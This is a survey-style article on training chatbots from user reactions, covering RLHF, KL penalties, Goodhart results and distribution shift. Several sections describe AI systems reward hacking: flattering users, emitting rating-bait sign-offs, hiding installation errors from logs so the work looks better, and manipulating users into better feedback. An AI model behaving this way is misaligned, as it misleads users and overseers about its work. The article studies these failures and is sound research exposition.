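# Objective misspecification and distribution shift in dialogue agents trained on user interactions

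## How a chatbot is trained by imitation and then on its users' reactions

A dialogue agent is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. The term covers chat companions, shopping helpers and general assistants such as ChatGPT, including those that can also search the web or edit files. Nearly all current dialogue agents run on a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next word or word fragment.

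Developers usually start by training a dialogue agent to imitate text that people have written. They then adjust it with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score (the reward) for each, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. A dialogue agent's actions are its replies. The score can come from its users' reactions, such as whether they click a thumbs-up, complain, keep talking or come back the next day.

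Training a chatbot on users' reactions has two problems. The first is objective misspecification. A user's reaction may differ from what the user wants, so the agent can get more of the reactions it is trained to seek while serving people worse. The second is distribution shift, in which conversations change until the data behind the reward no longer represent them. This happens partly because the users change and partly because the trained agent replies differently.

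### The imitation stage

In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the model a very large body of text and adjust its internal parameters so that it predicts each next word better. The resulting model can produce many facts but is a poor conversation partner. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B after pretraining alone. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continued with George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline in an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

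To make such a model answer users, developers train it further to predict example replies. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, and together with pretraining it makes up the imitation stage. The choice of examples matters. Chai Research runs an app where people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. Its engineers found that ordinary conversation data led to bland replies, so they used novels and other literature instead, according to *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023).

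Below, x denotes the conversation so far, ending with the user's latest message, and y denotes a reply. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing replies, and π(y | x) is the probability of reply y after conversation x. The imitation stage produces a starting policy, π₀, which reinforcement learning then modifies.

Mathur and Singh (2018), in *The Rapidly Changing Landscape of Conversational Agents*, trace the modern approach to training chatbots by imitation to a 2015 system that generated each reply from the preceding utterance, with no hand-written rules. They point out that the main weakness of this approach is that accuracy at predicting the next utterance does not measure whether a conversation achieved its purpose, which is to exchange information, often over many turns.

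### Paid raters and users

The usual remedy is to bring in human judgement, and for several years that mostly meant the judgement of paid raters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, sets out the standard recipe. After fine-tuning, the model generates several replies to the same prompt, people rank or compare them, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply people will prefer. They then optimise the policy against the reward model's scores. The best-known early case is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For that project OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes, and chose them by a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted harmful outputs. (Many developers now add a further round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable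 answers, such as mathematics, where no one's opinion enters.)

A paid rater judges other people's conversations by the developer's written guidelines, while a user comes to the chatbot with a purpose and judges the conversation, if at all, by whatever standard they like. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, argues that this difference becomes important at scale because raters' judgements may not reflect everyday users' priorities.

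A user signal is anything in a user's behaviour that a developer records and uses as feedback. Explicit signals are ratings the user gives deliberately, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a heart, or a number of stars. Implicit signals are things the user does for some other reason, such as sending another message, correcting the chatbot, pressing the button for a different reply, or returning the next day. The length and sentiment of the user's next message are also implicit signals. Usage varies, and Han and colleagues call even hearts implicit.

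Developers want these signals partly because the alternative is slow and expensive. According to Irvine and colleagues, contractors may have to rank tens of thousands of replies for each system, and they find it hard to say which of two replies is more engaging. User conversations accumulate through ordinary use. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) counts them among the most abundant data that language models produce and notes that developers typically discard them. They also come from the people the agent is meant to serve, rather than from contractors.

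Explicit feedback from users is rare, with about one message in a thousand receiving a heart on Meta's assistant. Because asking for more ratings can disrupt the conversation, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied users' follow-up messages in two large collections of real chats. Training on the content of these messages helped on short, human-designed test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Results are better in some narrower settings. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) reports that feedback from shoppers' behaviour improved an agent's recommendations, while feedback from what they said in the dialogue improved its handling of their objections.

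### From a reaction to a reward

To turn a log of clicks and messages into a reward, developers must decide how to judge a reply by the events that follow it, and their rules can be quite crude. Chai's engineers tried three. The first counted a reply as engaging if the user went on to send at least K more messages, so with K set to 1, any response from the user was enough. The second counted a reply as good unless the user asked for another version of it. The third used star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies. The engineers then trained a reward model on these labels to estimate the probability that a given reply, in its context, would be labeled good.

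Meta's procedure was similar. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a reply had received a heart, using a million labeled replies, each with up to ten turns of preceding conversation. Because hearts are rare, they raised the share of hearted replies in the data to 10%. They chose hearts over other signals because hearts were numerous enough, easy to interpret as positive, and correlated with users staying on. Companies often most want to increase return visits, but these are awkward to train on because they take days or weeks to observe and are hard to tie to any one reply.

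A chatbot can be trained on its users' reactions without a reward model. Kleine Buening and colleagues compare the probability the model originally gave each word of a reply with the probability the same model gives that word when the user's next message is added to its input. In one example, the user asks for YES or NO, the agent replies that yes, water is wet, and the user complains that the answer should have been one word. Adding the complaint makes the surplus words less probable, so training makes the policy less likely to produce them.

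Each method gives the developer a number that training will raise, called the proxy reward, r(x, y). It stands in for the true value, v(x, y), which is how well the reply serves what the user wants and does not appear in any log.

### Updating the agent and sending it out again

The simplest way to use a reward model leaves the agent's parameters alone. In best-of-N sampling, the system draws N replies from the policy and shows the user the one with the highest score. Chai did this, with N set to 4 in its first experiments. The other way is to change the policy itself, so that high-scoring replies become more probable. Developers commonly choose the policy that maximises

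E[r(x, y)] − β · E[log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))],

where E means the average over conversations and over the replies that π produces. The first term is the average proxy reward. The second is the KL penalty (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler), which grows as the new policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting policy. The developer sets β: a large value holds the agent close to π₀, and a small one lets it go wherever the reward leads. Meta combined the two approaches. Its engineers drew four replies at a time, used the selected ones to update the policy, and added a KL penalty, while separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety.

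The developer then releases the new version to users, often in an A/B test, in which the developer randomly assigns users to the old or the new version and compares the results. Conversations with the new version supply the next batch of signals. According to current textbooks, real systems rarely go through this sequence only once. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the coding company Cursor collects billions of tokens (words and word fragments) from users' sessions with its coding agent, converts the users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and deploys it, all in about five hours.

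The speed helps keep the data on-policy, meaning that the current version of the agent produced the conversations. On-policy data show how people react to the agent as it is now. Off-policy data, which come from another agent or an earlier version, are easier to get. Kleine Buening and colleagues, for example, trained small open models on chats in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the replies. But the users in those chats were reacting to different models from the ones being trained. Jackson and colleagues add that off-policy training raises the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

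### From telephone systems to MILABOT

The idea is older than large language models. Around 2000, researchers at AT&T used reinforcement learning to tune NJFun, a telephone service that suggested things to do in New Jersey. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2011), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, describe 42 situations in which the system had two sensible options, such as whether or not to confirm what it had heard. The system chose at random during 311 training calls from 54 employees, and the team then worked out which choices most often led to a completed task. Completion rose from 52% to 64%, a gain just short of conventional statistical significance. The callers' own ratings ("good", "so-so" or "bad") did not change significantly. Walker (2011), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, studied a system that read out email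 by phone and had a related concern that user satisfaction, task completion and user effort each miss something essential when used alone as the reward. Walker therefore fitted a combined measure of performance from recorded dialogues.

NJFun's designers could compute task completion because they had set the callers' tasks. Nobody knows an ordinary caller's task in advance, so the system has to rely on what callers are willing to reveal. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) had a Cambridge restaurant phone line ask callers whether the call had succeeded only when the reward model's estimate was uncertain. Even willing users can be hard to interpret. Cobot was a program that had been chatting in the text-based online community LambdaMOO since 1999, and its makers added reinforcement learning in May 2000. Members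 could then type commands to reward or punish it, and hugs and spanks also counted, at a lower weight. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues logged 3,171 such events from 254 people over five months. The average reward fell even though Cobot had come to match the preferences of its most dedicated trainers. Those trainers gave less feedback once it behaved as they liked, and the researchers also suspected that the novelty had worn off.

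MILABOT, from 2017, is the clearest forerunner of current practice. A Montreal team built it for the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition for agents that make small talk through the company's smart speakers. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes its 22 components, which each proposed a reply, and the policy that chose one. When a user mentioned having two rabbits, the proposals ranged from a fact about the names for male and female rabbits to "bye doggie". The team first trained a scoring model on about 200,000 labels from paid raters. The raters tended to overrate generic replies, which are acceptable once but tiresome when repeated, so the team lowered some of those labels.

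Users could then score a conversation from 1 to 5 at the end. One version of the policy learned directly from these scores. The team divided each score evenly among the conversation's turns, but gave a turn zero reward if the user's next utterance had negative sentiment. The scores were noisy, and a reward model fitted to 4,340 scored dialogues had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with the scores users gave. Many users gave no score, and dissatisfied users were probably less likely to give one.

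In the first A/B test, with about 200 users for each of six policies, the version trained directly on users' scores averaged 2.86, the same as a simple hand-written rule. The highest-scoring version, at 3.15, was trained in a simulation built from recorded Alexa conversations, using rewards from the raters' scoring model. The version trained on user scores had the longest conversations, at 37.5 utterances compared with 30.3 for the highest-scoring version, though the margins of error overlap. Serban and colleagues suspected that some of the extra length came from frustrated people repeating themselves.

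### Two separate problems

Training a chatbot on Meta's hearts is an example of objective misspecification. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation warmly. When Han and colleagues trained the model too hard on predicted hearts, it began to produce repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which are no use to someone who wants help with a cover letter. The proxy reward r rises while the true value v stays the same or falls. Exploiting such a gap is called reward hacking.

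MILABOT's users are an example of distribution shift. The first test ran during the American summer holidays, when the team expected more children than usual. Later users had often talked to rival bots in the competition, which had changed what they expected. A policy trained on July's conversations can serve these later users badly even if every score in July was honest and accurate. Training itself can also cause a shift by leading the agent to give replies unlike any that the reward model has scored. Collecting new conversations would help with distribution shift, but it would do little about the sign-offs, because users would still tend to give hearts to warm goodbyes.

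## Theory: how rewarding a proxy can work against the goal

Developers choose a user signal because it looks sensible in the data they have. Meta's engineers, for instance, picked hearts partly because they correlated with users staying on. Such a signal can match users' interests quite well in old conversations but stop matching them once an agent is trained to elicit it. The mathematics is fairly simple, and an example with three possible replies shows most of it.

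### What counts as misspecified

As before, r(x, y) is the proxy reward for reply y in conversation x, and v(x, y) is the reply's true value to the user. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a reward misspecified whenever it fails to rank replies by true value, for example when reply A serves the user better than reply B but B gets the higher score.

Training does not pick single replies, though. It adjusts probabilities, so averages matter too. Write R(π) for the average proxy reward of a policy π, and V(π) for its average true value. In a broader sense, an objective is misspecified if there are two policies π and π′ such that

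R(π′) > R(π) but V(π′) < V(π).

Moving from π to π′ then looks like progress in the developer's figures and makes users worse off.

The broader definition covers cases that the ranking of replies misses. For example, three replies might be worth 0, 0.4 and 1 to the user and have proxy rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1, so the proxy ranks them correctly. An agent that always gives the middle reply averages 0.6 on the proxy and 0.4 in value, while an agent that gives the worst or the best reply with equal probability averages 0.5 on both. The first agent therefore earns more reward even though the second is better for users.

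### The policy that training aims for

The developer's usual objective, the average proxy reward minus the KL penalty, has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible replies, and it serves only to make the probabilities add up to 1.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a popular way of training on preferences without a separate reward model, gives the derivation. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. Putting this in place of r in the objective makes the π₀ terms cancel, which leaves

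β log Z(x) − β · E[log(π(y | x) / π*(y | x))].

The first term does not depend on π. The average in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*.

Training multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales, so only differences in reward affect the result. If one reply scores 0.3 more than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of 2.7 when β is 0.3 and 20 when β is 0.1. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a rule for updating beliefs, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also point out that without the penalty the policy collapses and the agent loses the variety it had learned from human text. Actual training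 only approximates π*, so *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the formula an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

### Three replies to one message

Suppose a user asks an assistant to review a business plan. The assistant can give an unhelpful reply, a helpful one that points out the plan's weaknesses, or a flattering one. Users enjoy flattery and rate it highly, but it does them little good.

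| Reply | Starting probability π₀ | Proxy reward r | True value v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Helpful | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Flattering | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Before any optimisation, the average proxy reward is 0.50 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.9, or about 0.42. The same sum with the true values gives about 0.47. Across the starting policy's replies, proxy and value have a correlation of about 0.70, which would probably reassure a developer who checked it. The correlation is this high because helpful replies score better than unhelpful ones and flattering replies are too rare to lower it much.

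When β is 0.3, the multipliers exp(r/β) are 1.95 for the unhelpful reply, 7.39 for the helpful one and 20.09 for the flattering one. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 0.97, 3.33 and 1.00, which add up to 5.30. Dividing by that total gives new probabilities of 0.18, 0.63 and 0.19. The average proxy reward rises to 0.58 and the average value to 0.56, so users are better off.

With β at 0.1, the multipliers become 7.39, 403 and 8,103. After rescaling, the unhelpful reply has a probability of 0.01, the helpful one 0.31 and the flattering one 0.69. The average proxy reward rises to 0.80, but the average value falls to 0.32, well below where it started.

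| | Unhelpful | Helpful | Flattering | Mean proxy | Mean value | Correlation of r and v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| β = 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.32 | −0.94 |

At first, most of the probability the unhelpful reply loses goes to the helpful one, because the helpful reply was common to begin with. Later, the unhelpful reply has hardly any probability left to lose, and the flattering reply gains probability at the expense of the helpful one.

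The last column explains the turning point. As 1/β increases, the average value changes at a rate equal to the covariance of r and v under the current policy, which has the same sign as their correlation. The covariance is positive at the start, reaches zero when β is close to 0.3, and is negative from then on. Once β falls below about 0.15, users would have been better off with no optimisation. The average proxy reward rises the whole way because its rate of change is the variance of r, which cannot be negative, so a chart of the reward would not show the developer that the average value had started to fall.

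How much harm a flawed reward does depends heavily on the starting policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) expresses the change in any behaviour as a covariance under the starting policy, and finds that the change is close to zero when the starting policy almost never behaves that way. If the flattering reply had begun at one in a thousand instead of one in twenty, with the unhelpful reply making up the difference, setting β to 0.1 would have raised flattery only to about 4%, and the average value would have reached 0.76.

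### Proxies that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that it is nearly impossible to find a proxy that is simpler than the true goal but safe to maximise however strongly a model is trained on it. In the paper, two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, as in the broader definition above, and unhackable otherwise. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally.

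As in the coin toss, an agent can blend behaviours in any proportion, and its average reward is the matching blend of their rewards. If the relative gaps between the rewards of three behaviours differ under the proxy and the true reward, the two will rank some blend differently. The same result holds when we consider only good policies, meaning those within a fixed margin of the best proxy score, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

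If the agent has only a finite list of policies to choose from, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, apart from trivial cases. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that either cleans or skips each of three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning the other two rooms is worth more than cleaning the attic and earns nothing. The guarantee of an unhackable proxy does not cover language models, because they give every possible next word some probability and can adjust those probabilities by any amount.

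Calling a proxy hackable is a weak claim, however. Skalse and colleagues describe their own definition as arguably too strict, because a single misordered pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never encounter that pair. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that we cannot tell whether the resulting policy will do well or badly just from knowing that a proxy is hackable.

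### A correlation that breaks down

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a definition of reward hacking that aims to match more closely what people mean by the term. It excludes proxies no one would choose, such as the negative of the true reward, and specifies how bad the outcome has to be. A proxy qualifies if it correlates positively with the true reward across the starting policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy. In the business-plan example, the agent trained with β at 0.1 is reward hacking and the one trained with β at 0.3 is not.

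One of Laidlaw and colleagues' cases is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars help to regulate the flow. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. When they optimised average speed, the automated cars blocked the on-ramps. Highway traffic moved quickly, but the cars behind them waited indefinitely. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and insulin dosing, in a small grid world, and in a language model. In each case, the proxy correlated positively with the true reward at the start, but the true reward fell after the proxy was optimised.

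They also proved a limit on the damage. Let ρ be the correlation of r and v under the starting policy, and σᵣ and σᵥ their standard deviations. For any policy π that does nothing the starting policy would never do,

(V(π) − V(π₀)) / σᵥ ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (R(π) − R(π₀)) / σᵣ − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ].

χ² (chi-squared) is another measure of how far π has moved from π₀. It is the ratio of new to old probability, averaged over what π does, minus 1. In the business-plan example with β at 0.3, the formula guarantees that the average value rises by at least 0.07, and the actual rise is 0.09. With β at 0.1, it guarantees only that the average value falls by no more than about 0.16, and the actual fall is 0.15.

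Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on χ². The KL penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it grows slowly for replies that used to be very unlikely, while the χ² penalty uses the ratio itself. When β is 0.1, the flattering reply's probability rises by a factor of nearly 14, but the logarithm of that is only 2.6. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, cites a separate theoretical result that also supports using χ².

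The second change is to compare the situations that the two policies get into, as well as the choices they make in each. This is equivalent to comparing choices alone for an agent that gives one reply and stops, but the two comparisons can differ a lot over many steps. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gave slightly smaller doses than the starting policy at each step led to blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

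The gains in the language-model test were modest. A small reward model served as the proxy, and a larger one stood in for the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. At the strengths that worked best, the KL penalty gave 16.81 and the χ² penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the spread between training runs with KL. A developer who cannot observe v would have trouble finding those strengths. The insulin simulation gave a much clearer result. The usual KL penalty left the true reward slightly below that of the starting policy, while the χ² penalty on situations and actions closed most of the gap to a policy trained on the true reward. The insulin result matters for dialogue agents because developers increasingly train them over whole conversations and tasks.

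### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty can also fail altogether. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as the true value plus an error, r = v + e. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The penalty can fail when the error is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

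Suppose the true value is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, with a finite average. Kwa and colleagues proved that some policies then achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, yet are no better for users than the starting policy. Such a policy behaves almost exactly as before, but very rarely gives a reply whose proxy reward is far higher than its true value.

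A numerical example shows why the penalty fails to prevent this. Suppose the new policy makes an error above 1,000 in one reply out of a thousand, which adds at least 1 to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence is only about 0.013 if the starting policy's chance of an error above t was 1/t³, a heavy tail, but about 0.99 if the chance was e^(−t), which is not heavy-tailed. If the error is instead above a million and occurs in one reply out of a million, the divergence falls to almost zero in the heavy-tailed case and stays at about 1 in the other. In the formula for π*, a heavy tail makes Z infinite for every β, so no optimal policy exists.

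Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises the average true value without bound. To see whether rewards are light-tailed in practice, they tested two open reward models, partly by scoring 16,000 passages written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, and hence light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for word sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

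Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out this failure, and many user signals are bounded. The predicted probability of a heart cannot exceed 1 and a star rating cannot exceed 5, but the number of further messages has no upper limit.

Independence is the more doubtful condition. In the business-plan example the errors are all small, but the largest, +0.8, belongs to the reply with the lowest value, which is enough to cause the harm. Kwa and colleagues think a similar dependence between error and true value explains why other researchers have measured over-optimisation with reward models that appear light-tailed. They also show that the harm can occur even when the error averages zero at every level of true value. If the proxy is noisy for middling replies and exact for very good and very bad ones, strong selection on the proxy picks out middling replies that it happens to overrate.

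### Why users' reactions are a poor guide to what they want

At DeepMind, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, classified a designer's mistakes by where they enter:

- **The data.** The rewards may be wrong, the simulated people in training may not behave like real ones, or the text may contain errors and biases.
- **The training process.** If a system's answers affect the events that later determine its score, for example, it can learn to make self-fulfilling predictions.
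- **Unfamiliar situations.** The designer may not have worked out what the agent should do in them. Someone asked the language model GPT-3 which colourless green ideas sleep furiously, and it gave an earnest answer.

The third group is distribution shift, so Kenton and colleagues use "misspecification" more broadly than most work on proxy rewards does. They expect it to cause four kinds of bad behaviour: deception, manipulation, harmful content, and gaming the objective. Their definition of deception does not require intent. Roughly, a message is deceptive if the person responds in a way that would make sense if something false were true, and that response benefits the agent, including through a higher reward. An agent that earns good ratings by reporting work it has not done therefore meets the definition. Manipulation includes influencing users so that they give better feedback, which raises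 the further problem of agents that change their users.

User signals belong to the first group, and they can be wrong even when every user is honest. One reason is that few people respond and, as MILABOT's designers suspected, dissatisfied users may be the least likely to. Suppose 70% of users like a reply. If 2% of the pleased users and 0.5% of the displeased ones rate it, about 90% of the ratings will be positive. This bias would do little harm if it were the same for every reply, but replies also affect who responds. Training on the ratings will therefore favour an agent whose unhappy users leave quietly over one whose unhappy users stay to complain.

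Another problem is that users react within seconds, while the effects of advice may take months to appear. The user with the business plan presses thumbs-up long before the business opens. In a test reported in *RLHS* (2025), an AI system acted as a consultant, and evaluators saw a simulation of what happened next before giving feedback. Agents trained on this later feedback served users considerably better than agents trained on immediate reactions, and users were still highly satisfied.

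#### What users cannot see

Users also judge work they only partly observe. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give ChatGPT's web browsing as an example. Users rate the answer without seeing the pages ChatGPT read, and OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on their feedback.

In Lang and colleagues' model, the user sees some trace of what the agent did, forms a belief about what happened, and tends to prefer whichever outcome seems better given that belief. Standard training then maximises how good the work appears. They define two ways this can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the agent makes users overestimate its work by more than they otherwise would, and so appears to do better. In overjustification, the agent corrects users' underestimates, but doing so makes the result worse overall. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student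 who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, which tells the advisor more but leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

Their theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the user sees. Under this assumption, a policy that looks best to users but is not the best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with an optimal policy that looks worse to them.

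They illustrate this with an agent that installs software and can hide error messages from the log the user reads. If the log has no entry for a package, the user may think that the agent never tried to install it, or that it tried, failed and hid the error. When users think hiding is unlikely, training favours it. In a second case, a successful installation leaves no entry by default, and a suspicious user may assume that the agent skipped the package. Training can then favour a long, detailed log that the user would rather not read. In small simulations, the agent's behaviour switched at almost exactly the levels of suspicion that the theory predicts.

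A developer could try to correct for what users believe. In simulations by Lang and colleagues, this led to the best policy in three of four cases, one of them by luck. But even perfect knowledge of users' beliefs may not be enough. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so a developer can't learn from any amount of feedback on logs how much users would mind the suppression. These examples are deliberately tiny and use simulated users, so they are weak evidence of how often real assistants do such things. But the basic condition, a user who rates work without seeing all of it, is now common for agents that search the web or edit files.

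#### What people do and what they would choose

Even a fully informed user may act against their own considered preferences. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online platforms to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may have wanted more, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

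Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a reflective side, and takes the reflective side's view as what the user really wants. The user goes through a series of items, such as posts or videos. Each item is worth b on average for as long as the user still benefits, and costs 1 in time that the user could have spent elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that the user still benefits from going on. There is also a probability p that the item draws the impulsive side straight on to the next one, whether or not the user has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". The average session length T and the average net benefit S, for a user who chooses to visit, are

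T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (b − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p).

The term p/(1 − p) is the number of items the user consumes after having had enough. These items lengthen the session and reduce the benefit by the same amount.

Two platforms can therefore have the same average session length but benefit their users very differently. Let b be 3. With q at 0.8 and p at 0, the average session is 5 items long and the user gains 10. With q at 0.5 and p at 0.75, the average session is also 5 items long, but the user gains only 1. If the second platform raises p to 0.8, the average session lengthens to 6 items and the gain falls to zero. If p goes any higher, the user's reflective side decides not to visit. So a platform that adjusts only p to maximise session length will set it at the level where its users gain nothing. This happens even though Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants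 its users to be happy and takes long sessions as evidence that they are.

They proved that when the content that maximises session length is worse for users than the best available content, it is either more moreish or holds users' interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a series of long instructional videos where a short one would have been enough. Both seem possible in a chatbot. Chai's rule of counting the user's further messages could not distinguish an absorbing conversation from a compulsive one, or either of them from one in which the user has to ask the same question three times. The model is a simplification built for feeds of separate items, though, and a conversation in which each message depends on the last may behave differently.

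### When a proxy is good enough

These results do not show that training on a flawed reward must do harm. Much of the theory supports the common reply that a proxy may be good enough if the developer optimises it only mildly. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that maximising session length is close to ideal for users when nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item. Laidlaw and colleagues derived a bound that guarantees an improvement if the proxy reward has risen enough relative to the distance from the starting policy.

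The business-plan example supports the reply at β = 0.3, where the average value rises from 0.47 to 0.56 even though the reward ranks flattery first. But no choice of β raises the average above 0.56. An assistant that always gave the helpful reply would average 0.8, so mild optimisation captures little more than a quarter of the possible improvement. Experiments in small simulated environments point to a similar loss. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a cautious rule for stopping training early. The rule always prevented true reward from falling, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

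The developer also has to know when to stop, and the proxy reward can't show this because it keeps rising. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using satisfaction surveys as a check. Surveys yield far less data than clicks, but they may be enough to show whether the changes that increase engagement also increase user satisfaction. The check has to use the current agent's conversations. In the example, the correlation between proxy and value is already zero at β = 0.3, but it is still 0.70 in the original logs.

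## Theory: how the data stop matching the agent and its users

In the business-plan example, the correlation between reward and value fell because the agent's replies changed, even though the reward for each reply stayed the same. This is one of four forms of distribution shift that dialogue agents face. An agent trained by imitation has to continue from its own mistakes, which its human examples did not contain. A reward model has to score replies unlike any it was trained on. An agent trained on old logs has to estimate the value of replies that nobody tried. An agent may also change its users or drive some of them away.

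### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In the imitation stage, the agent learns to continue conversations that people wrote. After release, it continues conversations in which it wrote much of the text. If the agent misreads a request in its second reply, its third reply has to follow that mistake, and the training data may contain few examples of recovering from such mistakes.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, bound how much harm an agent's mistakes can do over a conversation. Let ε be the chance that the agent departs from what a human expert would do on a turn, measured on the expert's own conversations, and let T be the number of turns. If the loss from a bad turn is at most 1, the agent's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most εT². Roughly, the agent could first go wrong at any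 of T turns, with a chance of about ε at each, and a mistake can spoil up to T turns. With ε at 0.01 and T at 30, the bound is 9 more bad turns than the expert, although the agent errs on only one in a hundred turns in the expert's conversations.

The limit is lower if the developer gathers corrections on the agent's own conversations. In the DAgger algorithm, the current agent acts, the expert labels each situation the agent reaches with the right action, and the developer retrains the agent on all the labels collected. If the agent's error rate on its own conversations is ε, the extra loss is at most uεT, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When a mistake spoils only one turn, u is 1 and the limit is 0.3.

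Both limits are worst cases. A mistake at turn 20 can't affect the 19 turns before it, and accounting for this lowers the limit of 9 to 4.65. In a sequence-prediction example that Ross and colleagues cite, the same ε and T give about 3.9 expected mistakes. Corrections can also lose their advantage, because u can be as large as T when mistakes can't be undone. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no algorithm avoids quadratic growth, even if it can question the expert during training.

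More recent theory gives better guarantees for plain imitation. Language models learn by maximising the log probability of each next word. These log probabilities add up to that of the whole text, so training fits whole sequences as well as single words. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that with this kind of training the number of examples needed doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. This holds if the model can represent the expert exactly, the total reward has a fixed range, and the complexity of the set of possible policies doesn't grow with length. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse. However, if every turn earns its own reward and the expert sometimes varies their choices, as people do, the number of examples needed can still unavoidably grow with the square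 of the task's length.

No model represents human conversation exactly, so the problem returns. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, compared a trained model's error over whole sequences with the smallest error any model of the same type could achieve. They proved that any method that adds up word-by-word losses can multiply that smallest error by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the sequence's length. Other methods avoid this in principle but take too much computation. For a simple type of model that chooses between two symbols, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, reduced the factor to one that grows with the square root of the length. They identify this as the best an efficient method can do if it must produce a model of the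 same type.

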